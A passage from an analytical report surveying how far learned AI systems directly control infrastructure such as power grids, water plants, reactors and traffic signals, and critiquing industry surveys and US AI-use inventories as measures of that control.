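A pilot in eastern China may have gone further than the Swiss one. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning dispatch agent in Xinchang County. On 12 June 2026, solar output rose so high that power began flowing backwards from the local network. The agent issued commands to halt hydropower units and automatically changed the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt lines and three 10-kilovolt lines, and the reverse flow stopped.

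This would be an important case because the learned system apparently chose the actions itself, and some of them changed how lines were operating. Reinforcement learning would have moved from the simulated grids of the L2RPN competitions to a real grid, though a small, local one. But Xinhua is a state news agency, and it doesn't mention whether a dispatcher approved the commands. The words "instantly" and "automatically" suggest that nobody did. The case counts as probable until State Grid publishes the command log or describes the approval procedure.

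Xinhua also reports that the area's "renewable energy consumption rate" rose by about 32 percent in a year. If this rate is the share of renewable power used rather than wasted, it must have started below 76 percent, because a 32 percent rise from a higher level would have taken it above 100. Weather, new power lines and changes in demand could all have contributed, so the figure is weak evidence of the agent's effect.

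Elsewhere in China, AI is widespread but mostly advisory. China Daily (2025) reported that a dispatcher in Jiaxing, in the same province, used an assistant called Qihang to handle a tripped line. Qihang detects anomalies and writes work orders, and the dispatcher makes the decisions. CRI (2025), a state broadcaster, reported that State Grid had deployed its large Guangming model at headquarters and 27 provincial-level subsidiaries, with more than 600 uses planned or under way. Those uses include customer service and business management, so neither number measures control of the grid.

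In Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?*, Gao Hongchao, who works on a national research project, said that current law can't assign responsibility for a tool's errors, so grids can't make full use of AI for dispatch and mostly use it to assist decisions. His account is compatible with Xinhua's, because one county can run a pilot that the rest of the country isn't ready to copy. State Grid plans to extend the Xinchang system within Zhejiang, which would be a better test than the single afternoon in June.

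### Small devices and large fleets

Automation is already widespread among small devices in France. Jacquemart counts about 10 million water heaters there as flexible, and many of them start at night on an off-peak signal. But the heaters follow a fixed tariff signal, so their spread doesn't show how readily people would trust a learned system. Learned control might still spread fastest among small devices, because a mistake by one car charger leaves only one car uncharged, and the owner can let an app run it without a safety committee's approval.

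Automatic fault isolation on local grids also uses fixed rules, though it can look like AI. Sensors along a power line detect which sections carried the fault current. Software then opens the switches on either side of the damaged section and closes another to supply the customers beyond it from a neighbouring line. Utilities can let the software act without an operator because engineers wrote the rules and can test them for each line. A learned system could replace those rules, but they have already provided most of the gain in speed.

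There is less evidence that learned systems control fleets of small devices than marketing suggests. Industrial News reported in 2025 that the home-energy company 1KOMMA5° had approval to supply frequency control power with its Heartbeat AI software. The learned part may only forecast how much battery capacity will be free, while a fixed rule responds to the frequency. Virtual power plants coordinate many small devices as if they were one power station, and Gao considers the use of AI in China's to be at a "very early stage". According to Dialogue Earth, AI tools reduced peak demand in Shenzhen more than 150 times between 2023 and 2025. That is about once a week, but the count doesn't distinguish commands sent to devices from requests made to factory managers.

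A fleet of devices can be critical to the grid even if no single device is. Jacquemart estimates that changing when a million electric cars charge shifts about 500 MW of demand, roughly the size of France's primary reserve. France has 1.5 million electric cars and expects 10 million in 2030.

A shared error is much more dangerous than many separate ones. Take a million home chargers that draw 7 kW each, and suppose each has an independent 1 percent chance of switching on at the wrong moment. With N chargers of power s and an error probability p, the unwanted demand has

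mean = N × p × s and standard deviation = s × √(N × p × (1 − p))

The mean error is 70 MW and the standard deviation only 0.7 MW, so the grid operator would see a small and very predictable error. If all the chargers run the same model, and it has a 1 percent chance of switching them all on together, the mean is still 70 MW, but the actual error is either zero or 7,000 MW. Continental Europe keeps enough primary reserve to cover the sudden loss of 3,000 MW of generation, and about 430,000 of these chargers starting at once would match that.

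In practice many cars would be full or unplugged. Making each charger wait a random time of up to ten minutes before starting could also remove most of the danger. The 7,000 MW would then arrive at about 12 MW per second, which would give operators time to respond. This rule works like an interlock, and it has to be in the charger itself because a faulty update could disable it in the central software.

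Small devices therefore make it easy to begin, but they only postpone the need for approval until the fleet is large enough to matter to the grid. By then the software may already control devices in hundreds of thousands of homes. A simple count of devices would show fast progress during that period but not the point at which the fleet became critical. Weighting the count by the power that one piece of software can move would show that point.

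### Water

Water systems change more slowly than power grids. A town's storage tanks often hold many hours of supply, so a pump that starts twenty minutes late may affect nobody. This makes pumping well suited to control by a learned forecast. By 2013, about half of the water-supply systems in the Netherlands used predictive flow control, in which software forecasts demand from past consumption and adjusts production to keep the tanks within limits. In trials, it used a few percent less energy than controllers that only follow the tank level.

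Dutch operators thus used data-fitted forecasts in closed-loop control more than a decade before Swissgrid did. Like advanced process control, these systems are borderline, because engineers chose the forecasting method and wrote the rule that turns a forecast into a flow. If they count as learned, the water sector adopted learned control early. Newer and more fully learned systems probably exist, and a share from 2013 can't be used as an estimate of adoption today.

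The financial case for trying learned control is stronger in aeration. Sewage plants blow air into their tanks to supply oxygen to the bacteria that break down waste, and this often uses about half of the plant's electricity. A learned controller could lower the oxygen setpoint at night, when less sewage arrives, while an ordinary controller adjusts the blowers. An hour of too little oxygen would worsen the treatment, but sensors would show the problem and operators could raise the setpoint before the bacteria died.

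Chemical dosing is harder to hand over to a learned system than pumping. Too little chlorine can leave germs in drinking water, and too much can harm people directly. The long delays that make pumping errors less serious are a disadvantage in dosing, because badly treated water may reach customers before a laboratory result comes back. A utility could sensibly let a learned system run its pumps years before letting it choose a chlorine dose, so a single adoption figure for water would obscure the most important difference.

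### Nuclear plants

The known uses of learned systems at operating reactors do not include direct control of equipment. In 2024 the utility PG&E announced a generative AI tool for searching technical documents at Diablo Canyon in California. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) mentions plant monitoring systems and a workshop in September 2026 on AI in the nuclear sector, but describes no learned system that moves control rods, pumps or valves.

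According to that page, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications under an executive order of 29 September 2026. A keyword search for the old term alone would therefore make it look as if interest collapsed in late 2026, because it would miss documents that use the new one.

The obvious reason for caution about learned control of reactors is danger. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling. There is also less to gain than in a chemical plant, because most large reactors run steadily at full power on cheap fuel, which leaves a learned controller little to improve. If the controller caused an unnecessary one-day shutdown of a 1,000 MW reactor, it would cost the plant $1.2 million in lost electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, even if every safety system worked perfectly.

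New reactors could change this calculation. The largest award in the Genesis Mission, $60 million over three years, goes to Prometheus, a project at Idaho National Laboratory. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports that the project aims to use AI to halve both reactor development times and operating costs. Much of the time saving could come from design work, without any learned control. The operating-cost goal is more relevant, because a small reactor spreads the cost of a full control-room crew over less electricity, which gives its owner a stronger reason to automate. PNNL (2026), another national laboratory, also expects Genesis funding to help modernise existing plants. These are research goals, and none amounts to permission for a learned system to control a reactor.

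### Roads and railways

Google's Green Light, announced publicly in 2023, is at least partly a learned system, but it doesn't control traffic lights directly. It uses driving data from Google Maps to model traffic at a junction and suggests new timings. A city engineer then decides whether to enter them.

Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, directly controls traffic signals and started at nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012. Each junction's computer predicts when approaching vehicles will arrive, calculates a schedule that reduces their total waiting time, and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way. In the first trial, travel times fell by about a quarter. But Surtrac uses ordinary optimisation, with a scheduling method written by engineers, so its success is weak evidence about learned systems.

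Alibaba's City Brain in Hangzhou is closer to learned control. It uses trained models to analyse video from traffic cameras, and by 2018 the company said it controlled the lights at more than 100 junctions in one district. It is unclear how much of the signal timing was learned. The descriptions of these three systems are three to fourteen years old, and cities may have changed how much authority they give any of them since then.

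A mistake by traffic-signal timing software usually causes a traffic jam at worst. A separate monitor in the roadside cabinet switches the lights to flashing if two conflicting directions get a green signal together, so the timing software doesn't have to be reliable enough to prevent crashes. A city can also try the software at one junction first. With so few obstacles, roads may have moved towards direct control earlier than any other public network, though mostly with systems that weren't learned.

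Railways are as well protected as city traffic signals, but their networks are more tightly connected. A learned dispatcher would decide which train goes first. It could cause long delays but should not be able to cause a collision, because the interlocking still blocks conflicting routes. Holding one train for three minutes can make it miss its slot at the next junction and delay a dozen others, so a railway can't test learned control on one signal as a city can.

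Since the early 2020s, Deutsche Bahn has given dispatchers on some commuter lines recommendations from software the company calls AI, but people still make the decisions. AI4REALNET, an EU research project described in Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, develops learned systems for railways, power grids and air traffic control. The project works with networks that researchers can simulate, and its power-grid work led to an open-source tool, AINETUS. Most driverless metros follow fixed rules, so they are not evidence of faster progress.

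### Why the sectors differ

| Task | Time to act | Likely result of a mistake if separate protection works | Role of learned systems | Newest case described here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss balancing power | Minutes | Wasted money, less reserve | Acts without approval, though partly ordinary optimisation | 2025 |
| Local grid in Xinchang | Minutes | Lost generation, perhaps a local power cut | Issues commands; approval unclear | June 2026 |
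| Maintenance requests in California | Hours to days | A poor maintenance schedule | Advises | 2026 |
| Home batteries and chargers | Seconds to hours | An uncharged car, or a large swing if the error is shared | Unclear | 2025 |
| Dutch water pumping | Hours | Low tanks, wasted energy | Fitted forecast sets the flow | By 2013 |
| Nuclear reactors | Seconds to hours | Shutdown and lost output | Monitoring and document search | 2024 to 2026 |
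| Traffic lights | Seconds | Traffic jams | Advises in Green Light; acts in City Brain, learned share unclear | 2018 to 2023 |
| Train dispatching | Minutes | Widespread delays | Advises | Early 2020s |

The best-documented cases of learned systems being given direct control involve actions taken at intervals of a few minutes. Operators at Yokkaichi adjusted their valves every 15 minutes, Google's cooling system acts every five, and Swissgrid's reserve starts within minutes. At that pace a person can do the job but gets tired of it or falls behind, and having to approve each action removes much of the benefit. People are much too slow for some tasks, such as responding in the first seconds after a power station fails, but fixed automation took those over long ago and already works. For maintenance requests and other decisions that can take days, a system that only gives advice causes little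 delay.

A good simulator doesn't seem to be enough to persuade an owner to use a learned controller. Nuclear plants have some of the best simulators, since crews train for years on full copies of their own control rooms, yet reactors are at the cautious end of the table. Power grids also have good models, although outside developers often can't get the data to build them. Many of these controllers probably do need a simulator to be trained safely.

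The consequences of mistakes that remain after separate protection has acted fit the pattern better. They are minor for traffic lights and moderate for Swiss balancing power, while a reactor shutdown is expensive. Unit size matters partly for the same reason, because a county's 10-kilovolt lines can fail without blacking out a province. This ranking is tentative because it rests on a handful of cases, and chance management decisions clearly matter too. Swissgrid's advisory tool might still be unused if the teams had not agreed to try automating it.

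### Reconstructing what the software did

Uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are also holding back wider use of AI by utilities, Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, published in October by the trade outlet Utility Dive. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, which actions it had taken and why. This is one person's judgement, not a measured share.

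The first two parts of the problem concern record-keeping. If a controller reads 5,000 measurements every five minutes and each takes 8 bytes, a year of its inputs takes up about 4.2 gigabytes. The utility would also have to keep every version of the model, each command it proposed, each command the equipment accepted, and the name of anyone who approved or changed a command. These records take little space, but they are awkward to collect because the forecast, the optimiser and the plant control system may come from three different vendors.

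Explaining why the software acted is harder. An engineer can read the line of a fixed rule that opened the breaker, but to explain a learned system's decision, an investigator can load the saved model, feed it the same measurements and change them one at a time to see which one altered the decision. In Xinchang, for example, this could show whether the agent would still have halted the hydropower units with 5 percent less sunshine. For this test, the utility must have saved the exact model that was running on 12 June, and a system that retrains itself every night would have replaced that model by the next morning.

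## Surveys of operators and utilities

Cases like Swissgrid's autopilot show that learned control is possible, but not how common it is. A survey could show how common it is, because it also reaches companies that don't announce their use of it. But most surveys of AI in industry record only whether a company uses AI, so a chatbot that answers billing questions can count the same as software that opens breakers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's power grids, ran one of the few surveys that separate kinds of use.

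### Load forecasts and switching orders

NERC published its survey results in a white paper in November 2024. The 47 respondents scored 16 possible uses of AI from 0 to 5, where 0 meant they would not use it, 3 meant they were testing it and 5 meant they had it in production. Load forecasting, which predicts how much electricity customers will need, had the highest mean score, at 2.83. Generating switching orders had the lowest, at 1.08, and no respondent scored it above 3.

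None of NERC's respondents had learned systems drafting switching orders in production. A switching order lists the steps for opening and closing breakers and switches in a safe sequence, for example before a crew repairs a line. It affects equipment much more directly than a load forecast does, but a person can still check it before anything moves. If utilities were about to let learned systems operate breakers, at least a few would probably already use them to draft these orders.

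This is suggestive, but a utility could skip the drafting stage, as the agents in the L2RPN competitions do when they send commands straight to a simulated grid. Caution may also not be the only reason for the low score. Utilities have decades of demand data and can check each forecast against what customers used, but they have no such simple test for a switching order.

The means also do not show how many companies had reached production. With 47 answers, load forecasting would have a mean of 2.83 if 26 companies were in production, one was testing and 20 refused, but also if 39 were testing, eight were at level 2 and none were in production. Published counts for each score would show how many companies were in production.

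The finding that no utility used a learned system in production for switching orders is clearer, but the sample of 47 utilities is small. If 5 percent of a large population of utilities had such a system, a random sample of 47 would have a 9 percent chance of including none of them.

These answers are a baseline for 2024. They predate Swissgrid's autopilot, the production version of CAISO's outage tool and the dispatch pilot in Xinchang. Language models have also become far better at drafting technical documents since then. Asking the same 16 questions again would be an easy way to measure the change.

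CIGRE, an international association of power-grid engineers, provides an older baseline. Its *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 109 participants from 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, conducted between late 2022 and early 2023. The survey identified applications where organisations were using AI or considering developing it, which are very different stages. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) draws on a survey of 110 experts. This is probably the same survey, in which case the two papers are not independent evidence. The 2024 paper concludes that grid operators need to change how they do research and development to make faster progress with AI.

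### EPRI's 260 uses

The most detailed successor to NERC's list comes from EPRI's Open Power AI Consortium, a group of utilities, technology companies and research institutes. Tuohy (2025), in *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning*, describes how EPRI collected 260 possible uses of AI across the energy sector and launched two surveys about them in October 2025. Utilities grade each use for priority and describe any demonstrations. Technology companies match their products to the same uses. Tuohy summarized the sector as "good ideas but generally low level of maturity and adoption".

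The priority a utility gives a learned system is a poor measure of how much control the system has. A utility might give top priority to a system that it won't let operate a breaker for ten years, or low priority to one that has been running its pumps since 2019 and needs no more work. The descriptions of demonstrations could be more useful if companies say whether a person approved each action.

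OPAI's form for utilities separates the functions well. Grid operations, outage management, and protection and control each have their own set of uses, as does the running of nuclear, gas and wind plants. But companies have to give their names, which may make them less candid about systems that would interest regulators or hackers. They also submit a separate form for each function, so anyone calculating adoption rates has to count companies rather than forms.

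EPRI presented insights from the survey to members on 17 December 2025, according to its *MRC Webcasts* (2025). EPRI Journal's *Why Data Readiness is One of Utilities’ Most Urgent AI Challenges* (2026) mentions findings on more than 250 uses but gives no figures for them. The article, from March 2026, still invites companies to fill in the survey, which was due to close in November. Its one concrete finding, from a survey of consortium members, is that poor data is a main obstacle to wider use of AI.

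### Executives report much higher numbers

Surveys of executives give the impression that the shift has mostly happened. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) surveyed more than 175 decision-makers at utilities in 19 countries and reports that 62 percent are "actively deploying AI at scale". Cisco, which sells industrial networks, asked them to pick their stage of AI adoption in industrial operations. The 62 percent combines "mature, scaled deployment" (17 percent) with "broad deployment across multiple sites" (45 percent). Another 23 percent reported early deployment, and 15 percent were exploring or piloting.

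Those four answers add up to 100 percent, so every utility in the results had some AI plans. Either Cisco surveyed only companies with some interest in AI or the survey offered no answer for the others. Only 18 percent said they were already seeing the outcomes they wanted, which is hard to reconcile with 62 percent deploying at scale. Cisco also asked which uses companies were "exploring or deploying", so a company that was only exploring process automation could give the same answer as one that had deployed it, such as ENEOS Materials.

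IBM's *Utilities in the AI era* (November 2025) reports that more than two in five utilities use AI in each of four areas, including outage management and energy demand management. Executives expect some uses to be nearly universal by 2028. "Outage management" may mean processing maintenance requests, as it does for CAISO's software. S&P Global (2026) surveyed IT and business staff at utilities and oil and gas companies and found wide adoption but inconsistent short-term returns.

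In a survey for Schneider Electric, which sells automation, 400 senior energy and industrial executives in 12 countries rated the autonomy of their own organisations. *Global study shows energy industry ramping up investment in autonomous operations* reports an average rating of level 3.52, which the company converts to "approximately 70% autonomy". The executives' average ambition for 2030 is level 4.02, or about 80 percent.

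The conversion appears to divide the level by five, which treats a rank as a quantity. The result doesn't mean that machines make 70 percent of the decisions or run 70 percent of the plants. The question was also about "autonomous maturity", so an executive whose refinery has good PID controllers and advanced process control could honestly choose a high level without having any learned system.

Automation Magazine reports that 8 percent of the British organisations claimed full autonomy, the lowest share of any country in the survey. If the 400 executives were spread evenly, each country had about 33, so the British figure would come from about three people. It also seems unlikely that full autonomy is more common than this in every other country surveyed, since one learned system controlling two valves at Yokkaichi was news around the world. Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries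 race to fully automate* gives another figure from the study: executives expect 50 percent of their sectors to be fully automated by 2030. That figure may come from a different question than the 80 percent figure, but a reader could easily take both as forecasts of the same thing.

Grid analysts report findings closer to NERC's. Aguirre and Skinner, in *Market Insight*, find that AI is spreading quickly in forecasting and planning, while autonomous real-time control remains limited. Their summary gives no numbers, but their finding probably differs from the 62 and 70 percent figures because it addresses a narrower question.

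### The nearest thing to a question about control

None of the published questions in these surveys covers whether a learned system can write to a controller or whether its output reaches equipment without approval. Surveys of industrial security staff come closest, because an attacker who takes over such a system could cause physical damage.

Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026) has three relevant questions. (OT is operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.) The first is about "AI that can take actions without step-by-step human instruction", but only for security work. The second is whether the organisation has a human-in-the-loop protocol for AI decisions that could affect physical processes, and the third is whether it has mapped which AI decisions could influence them.

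*Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a press release from Nozomi Networks, one of the survey's sponsors, reports that about 5 percent of respondents had action-taking AI in production and 16.2 percent had it in a pilot or proof of concept. This AI is security software, whose actions might include blocking a suspicious laptop. That isn't control of a valve, though it could interrupt a plant if the laptop belonged to an engineer in the middle of a repair.

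Only 11.9 percent of respondents had mapped and reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity. This suggests that many respondents would struggle to answer a direct question about control without asking somebody else. Many of the other 88.1 percent may have no such decisions to map, so the figure doesn't show how many have AI controlling equipment.

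The same release shows how much a figure can depend on its wording. In it, 87.7 percent of respondents are using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for industrial security, while 7.9 percent use it for several security functions. The *2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* (2024), from the security training organisation SANS, found that 10 percent of respondents used AI in their industrial security strategies. Comparing that 10 percent with the 87.7 percent would suggest that adoption had grown ninefold in two years, and comparing it with the 7.9 percent would suggest that adoption had fallen slightly. Neither comparison is fair, because the three figures measure different things.

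A newer survey by SANS and the security company OPSWAT covers AI systems connected to control systems, but it focuses on attacks and defences, and a connection may only let the AI read measurements. SANS (2026) scheduled a presentation of the results for 6 October. Industrial Cyber's *AI adoption in OT security is accelerating faster than governance*, a brief for an article about Takepoint's survey, describes the immediate concern as AI alerts and recommendations that influence staff, not autonomous control.

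### How the answers go wrong

NERC's interviewees sometimes did not realise that a tool used AI, or believed that one did when it didn't. Industrial Cyber's brief mentions AI that vendors build into their products and AI that employees use without permission, and a manager could easily miss either.

When the thing being measured is rare, false positives do the most damage. If p is the true share of sites with learned control, s the share of those sites that report it, and f the share of other sites that report it by mistake, the survey will find

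observed share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 2 percent of sites have learned control and 80 percent of those sites say so, while 3 percent of the others wrongly say yes. About 4.5 percent of all sites would then answer yes, and about two-thirds of those answers would be wrong. Confusion over the word "AI" at a few sites could therefore account for most of the apparent adoption.

Executives introduce a different error because they answer for whole companies. If 2 percent of sites have learned control, independently of each other, a company with 30 sites has a 45 percent chance of having it at one or more of them. Nearly half of the chief executives of such companies could then truthfully say yes, and journalists could report that nearly half of large companies let AI control equipment.

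Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that engineers were less confident than security chiefs that their industrial systems would survive an attack. Answers about control could differ in a similar way. In Cisco's survey, 44 percent of utilities had little or no cooperation between their IT and operations staff, so an IT director may not know which controllers accept outside commands.

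Vendors choose the questions in their surveys, so they can usually get a high number without falsifying anything. A company that sells networks benefits from a broad definition of deployment, and one that sells automation benefits from a scale that places its customers near the top. Differences in willingness to respond can also inflate the number. If sites with learned control are twice as likely to answer, a true share of 2 percent will appear as 3.9 percent even if everybody answers correctly.

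### Four questions for a control engineer

A better survey would pick sites at random and send just four questions to the engineer responsible for each site's control system.

A survey should ask operators, "In the past 30 days, has any software changed a setpoint or moved equipment at this site without a person approving each change? Leave out PID controllers, protective relays and interlocks." The form should offer separate boxes for setpoints and equipment, as well as "no" and "don't know". The wording leaves out "AI" and "autonomous" because respondents interpret them in too many ways. It also limits answers to past changes rather than plans or unused permissions. "Each change" excludes software that waits for a person to approve every action. A company that approves a whole day's operation in the morning and then lets the software run should answer yes.

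*"What are the vendor, product and version of that software, and which parts of it were fitted to data or trained in a simulator?"* The answer lets researchers check whether the system is learned without relying on whether the engineer thinks of it as AI. Conventional advanced process control would also show up in the answers, and researchers could categorize it separately. The version number would help them detect an update that turned an older controller into a learned one.

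*"During those 30 days, how many hours did the equipment run, and for how many of those hours did it accept commands from this software?"* The engineer should take both numbers from the plant's log, not from a status screen. The share of running hours in which the equipment accepted commands distinguishes a system that runs all month from one that operators tried for an afternoon.

A survey can ask, "What are the lowest and highest values the software may set, what range may an operator set, and on what date does the software's permission end?" Comparing the two ranges shows how much of the operator's freedom the software has. The date distinguishes a trial from standing permission, so the form needs a box for "no end date". Nearly everyone would answer yes to a vague question about "appropriate limits".

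Some owners will refuse to answer the last question for security reasons. The survey could instead ask for the software's range as a percentage of the operator's range, which would be of little use to an attacker. Unlike EPRI's form, it should also withhold company names from the people who analyse the answers.

### How many sites

Suppose the true share of sites with direct actuation authority rises from 2 to 5 percent between two surveys. With separate random samples, the number of sites needed in each is approximately

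n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.05. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The answer is about 590 sites per survey, of which about 12 would say yes the first time and 29 the second. At a response rate of 20 percent, each survey would need nearly 3,000 invitations.

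| Design | Completed answers needed in each survey |
|---|---|
| Separate samples, accurate answers | About 590 |
| The same, with a 90 percent chance of detecting the rise | About 780 |
| Separate samples, with the reporting errors described above (s = 0.8, f = 0.03) | About 1,580 |
| The same sites both times, with no withdrawals | About 265 |
| The same sites both times, where 4 percent gain learned control and 1 percent withdraw it | About 435 |

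NERC's 47 respondents would be far too few to detect the rise, since one or two positive answers could be chance. Even 400 sites, equal to the number of executives Schneider Electric surveyed, would detect it slightly less than two-thirds of the time. Reporting errors nearly triple the sample needed, so it is worth paying someone to phone every site that answers yes and a random selection of those that answer no.

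Surveying the same sites repeatedly is the most efficient option because it needs fewer responses. It would also record when sites withdraw direct control from a learned system. The surveyor would have to add new sites each time, though, because new plants may be the most likely to start with learned control.

Some sectors have too few sites for a sample survey to be useful. If a country has 130 refineries, a rise in adoption from 2 to 5 percent is a change from about three refineries to about six or seven. The only sensible approach is to ask all 130, which is easier for a regulator that can require an answer.

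## Official inventories and procurement records

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Each utility has to file an inventory of all AI uses in its operations, along with its policies for managing them. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) adds that the first filings were due in 60 days, on 16 November, and that utilities must report twice a year.

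Company announcements often leave out what the AI will control. In September 2026 Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, announced that it would use AI agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously". It declined to tell reporters which processes, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026), so they could involve handling invoices or running pumps. A utility in New York would have to list them in either case, and because the same companies report every six months, readers should also be able to see when a use disappears from the list.

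### The New York order

The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". These three categories match forecasting, advice and closed-loop control quite well. But a system qualifies if it does any one of them, so the inventory includes both demand forecasts and programs that open breakers, and a utility with fifty entries might have only forecasts. If the commission made utilities pick one of the three categories for each entry, the inventory would come close to measuring direct control.

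Read literally, the definition also covers a PID controller, which has a human-defined objective (the setpoint) and influences a real environment (the valve). The federal definition in 15 U.S.C. § 9401 starts almost identically but adds that AI systems turn what they perceive into models through automated analysis, which would probably exclude a PID controller. If one utility lists thousands of simple controllers and its neighbour lists none, their totals can't be usefully compared.

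Utilities must also state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or a generative model. This helps distinguish chatbots from other systems, but it doesn't distinguish a controller trained by reinforcement learning from an ordinary load forecast, because a utility could reasonably classify both as classical machine learning.

The commission admitted that the "actual extent and scope" of AI in utility operations "remains unclear". The uses it already knew about included predicting outages, analyzing drone images to manage vegetation, and a National Grid system that helps free up connection capacity for large customers. None of these operates equipment, but regulators picked the examples before they had an inventory, so the examples are weak evidence about what other AI utilities use. National Grid said it would file. By early December, neither the commission nor the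 press seemed to have published the contents of the first filings.

### The federal inventories

US federal agencies have published lists of their AI uses for several years. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, sets the rules for the latest round, which agencies had to publish by 28 January 2026. The lists cover uses that are in development, in pilots, in operation or retired. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as is most basic and applied research.

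The number of entries is a poor measure of growth. Agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025, and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) compares this with 1,757 for 2024, a rise of 105 percent. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a rise of only 70 percent. The totals for 2025 agree, but ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a higher 2024 total of about 2,133. The first version of the 2024 list lacked the Departments of Transportation and Education, as BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* notes, and late additions like these probably explain the gap.

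Even the lower figure partly reflects a large change in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started listing research projects, with no major change in actual use. Without NASA, the rise is about 51 percent. A new rule can also lower the count by letting agencies report 20 common uses, such as drafting documents and sorting email, collectively.

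Most of the entries are also not in operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's file, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 still in development and 314 retired. OMB defines a deployed use as one that an agency has "actively authorized or utilized", so an authorized system could count as deployed even if nobody has switched it on.

The retired entries are the most unusual part of the record, because companies rarely announce that they have stopped using something. An agency can list a use as retired only if it was in the previous year's inventory. Dividing 314 by 2,133 suggests that agencies drop about 15 percent of their AI projects a year. This estimate is rough, because some of those projects never got past development, and the rate for working controllers could be quite different. Agencies need to list a retired use for only one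 year, so a researcher has to save each year's file. OMB also lets agencies delete the identification numbers from the public version, which makes it hard to follow a project whose name has changed.

### Which federal uses could be direct control

OMB asks agencies to report each system's outputs, the problem it is meant to solve, its vendor and the date it started operating, but not whether its outputs reach equipment without a person's approval. FedScoop and AI Analytics count inventory entries by agency, but neither counts the systems that control equipment directly.

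The "high-impact" label narrows the search. It applies when an AI system's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB's governing memo, M-25-21, presumes that AI is high-impact when it performs safety-critical functions in infrastructure such as dams, electrical grids and traffic control. An agency can overrule the presumption after a review.

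Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that "principal basis" is an extremely narrow test. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, would rather ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision. Friedler's test seems better for decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, because an official who signs whatever the software recommends can still claim to have made the decision. But if the aim is to find direct control, that test would also include every forecast and advisory tool. A system that moves a dam gate without human approval is clearly the principal basis for the action, so the narrow test should catch it if the agency applies it honestly.

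AI Analytics counts 445 high-impact uses, and three-quarters of them belong to the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice. The agencies that run physical networks have very few:

| Agency | Infrastructure | High-impact uses |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Includes regional power administrations with their own transmission lines | 29 of 340 |
| Department of Transportation | Includes the air traffic control system | No more than 2 |
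| Department of the Interior | Includes the Bureau of Reclamation's dams | 0 |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | Dams, power stations and transmission lines | 0 |

The figure for Transportation is inferred from AI Analytics, which lists twelve agencies that account for 443 of the 445 uses, and Transportation isn't among them. The two zeros come from the Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* and TVA's inventory page.

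If every high-impact use at these four agencies were direct control of equipment, that would be at most 31 uses, or under 1 percent of the inventory. The true number is probably far lower, since the Energy Department also runs laboratories and personnel systems. But this upper limit covers only uses that the agencies themselves judged dangerous enough to call high-impact. A learned system could run the cooling in a federal office block in full closed loop without being classed as high-impact.

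The accuracy of official inventories also depends on how well agencies know their own systems. In July 2025, Interior's inspector general warned that the department had no comprehensive inventory of its AI, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Department of the Interior Outlines Progress in AI and Machine Learning* (2025). Federal auditors at the GAO had earlier told 15 agencies to complete or correct their lists. Inventories can also list tools that agencies don't use. According to FedScoop, the Transportation Department once listed ChatGPT as a coding aid in its air traffic organisation, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then denied using it in any of its systems.

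The inventory presumably omits the Army Corps of Engineers' dams, because the Corps is part of the Department of Defense, which is exempt. The Corps produces more hydropower than any other organisation in the country.

Reading the descriptions of 320 inventory entries could improve on this ceiling, and would take 16 hours at three minutes each. These comprise 131 entries under energy and environment, 79 under transportation, and another 110 from all agencies that the rules presumed to be high-impact but the agency decided were not. A disputed dam or grid system would be in that last group. This search would still miss some systems, because about a fifth of all entries fall outside the twelve topics that AI Analytics lists, and FedScoop found that agencies often left the topic blank.

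Inventory descriptions need careful reading, because a system can replace people without controlling any equipment. The Energy Department listed a Dataminr tool that alerts staff to incidents near the department's sites, including nuclear weapons facilities. FedScoop reports that the entry describes the AI as working "in place of a large team", but the tool only provides information.

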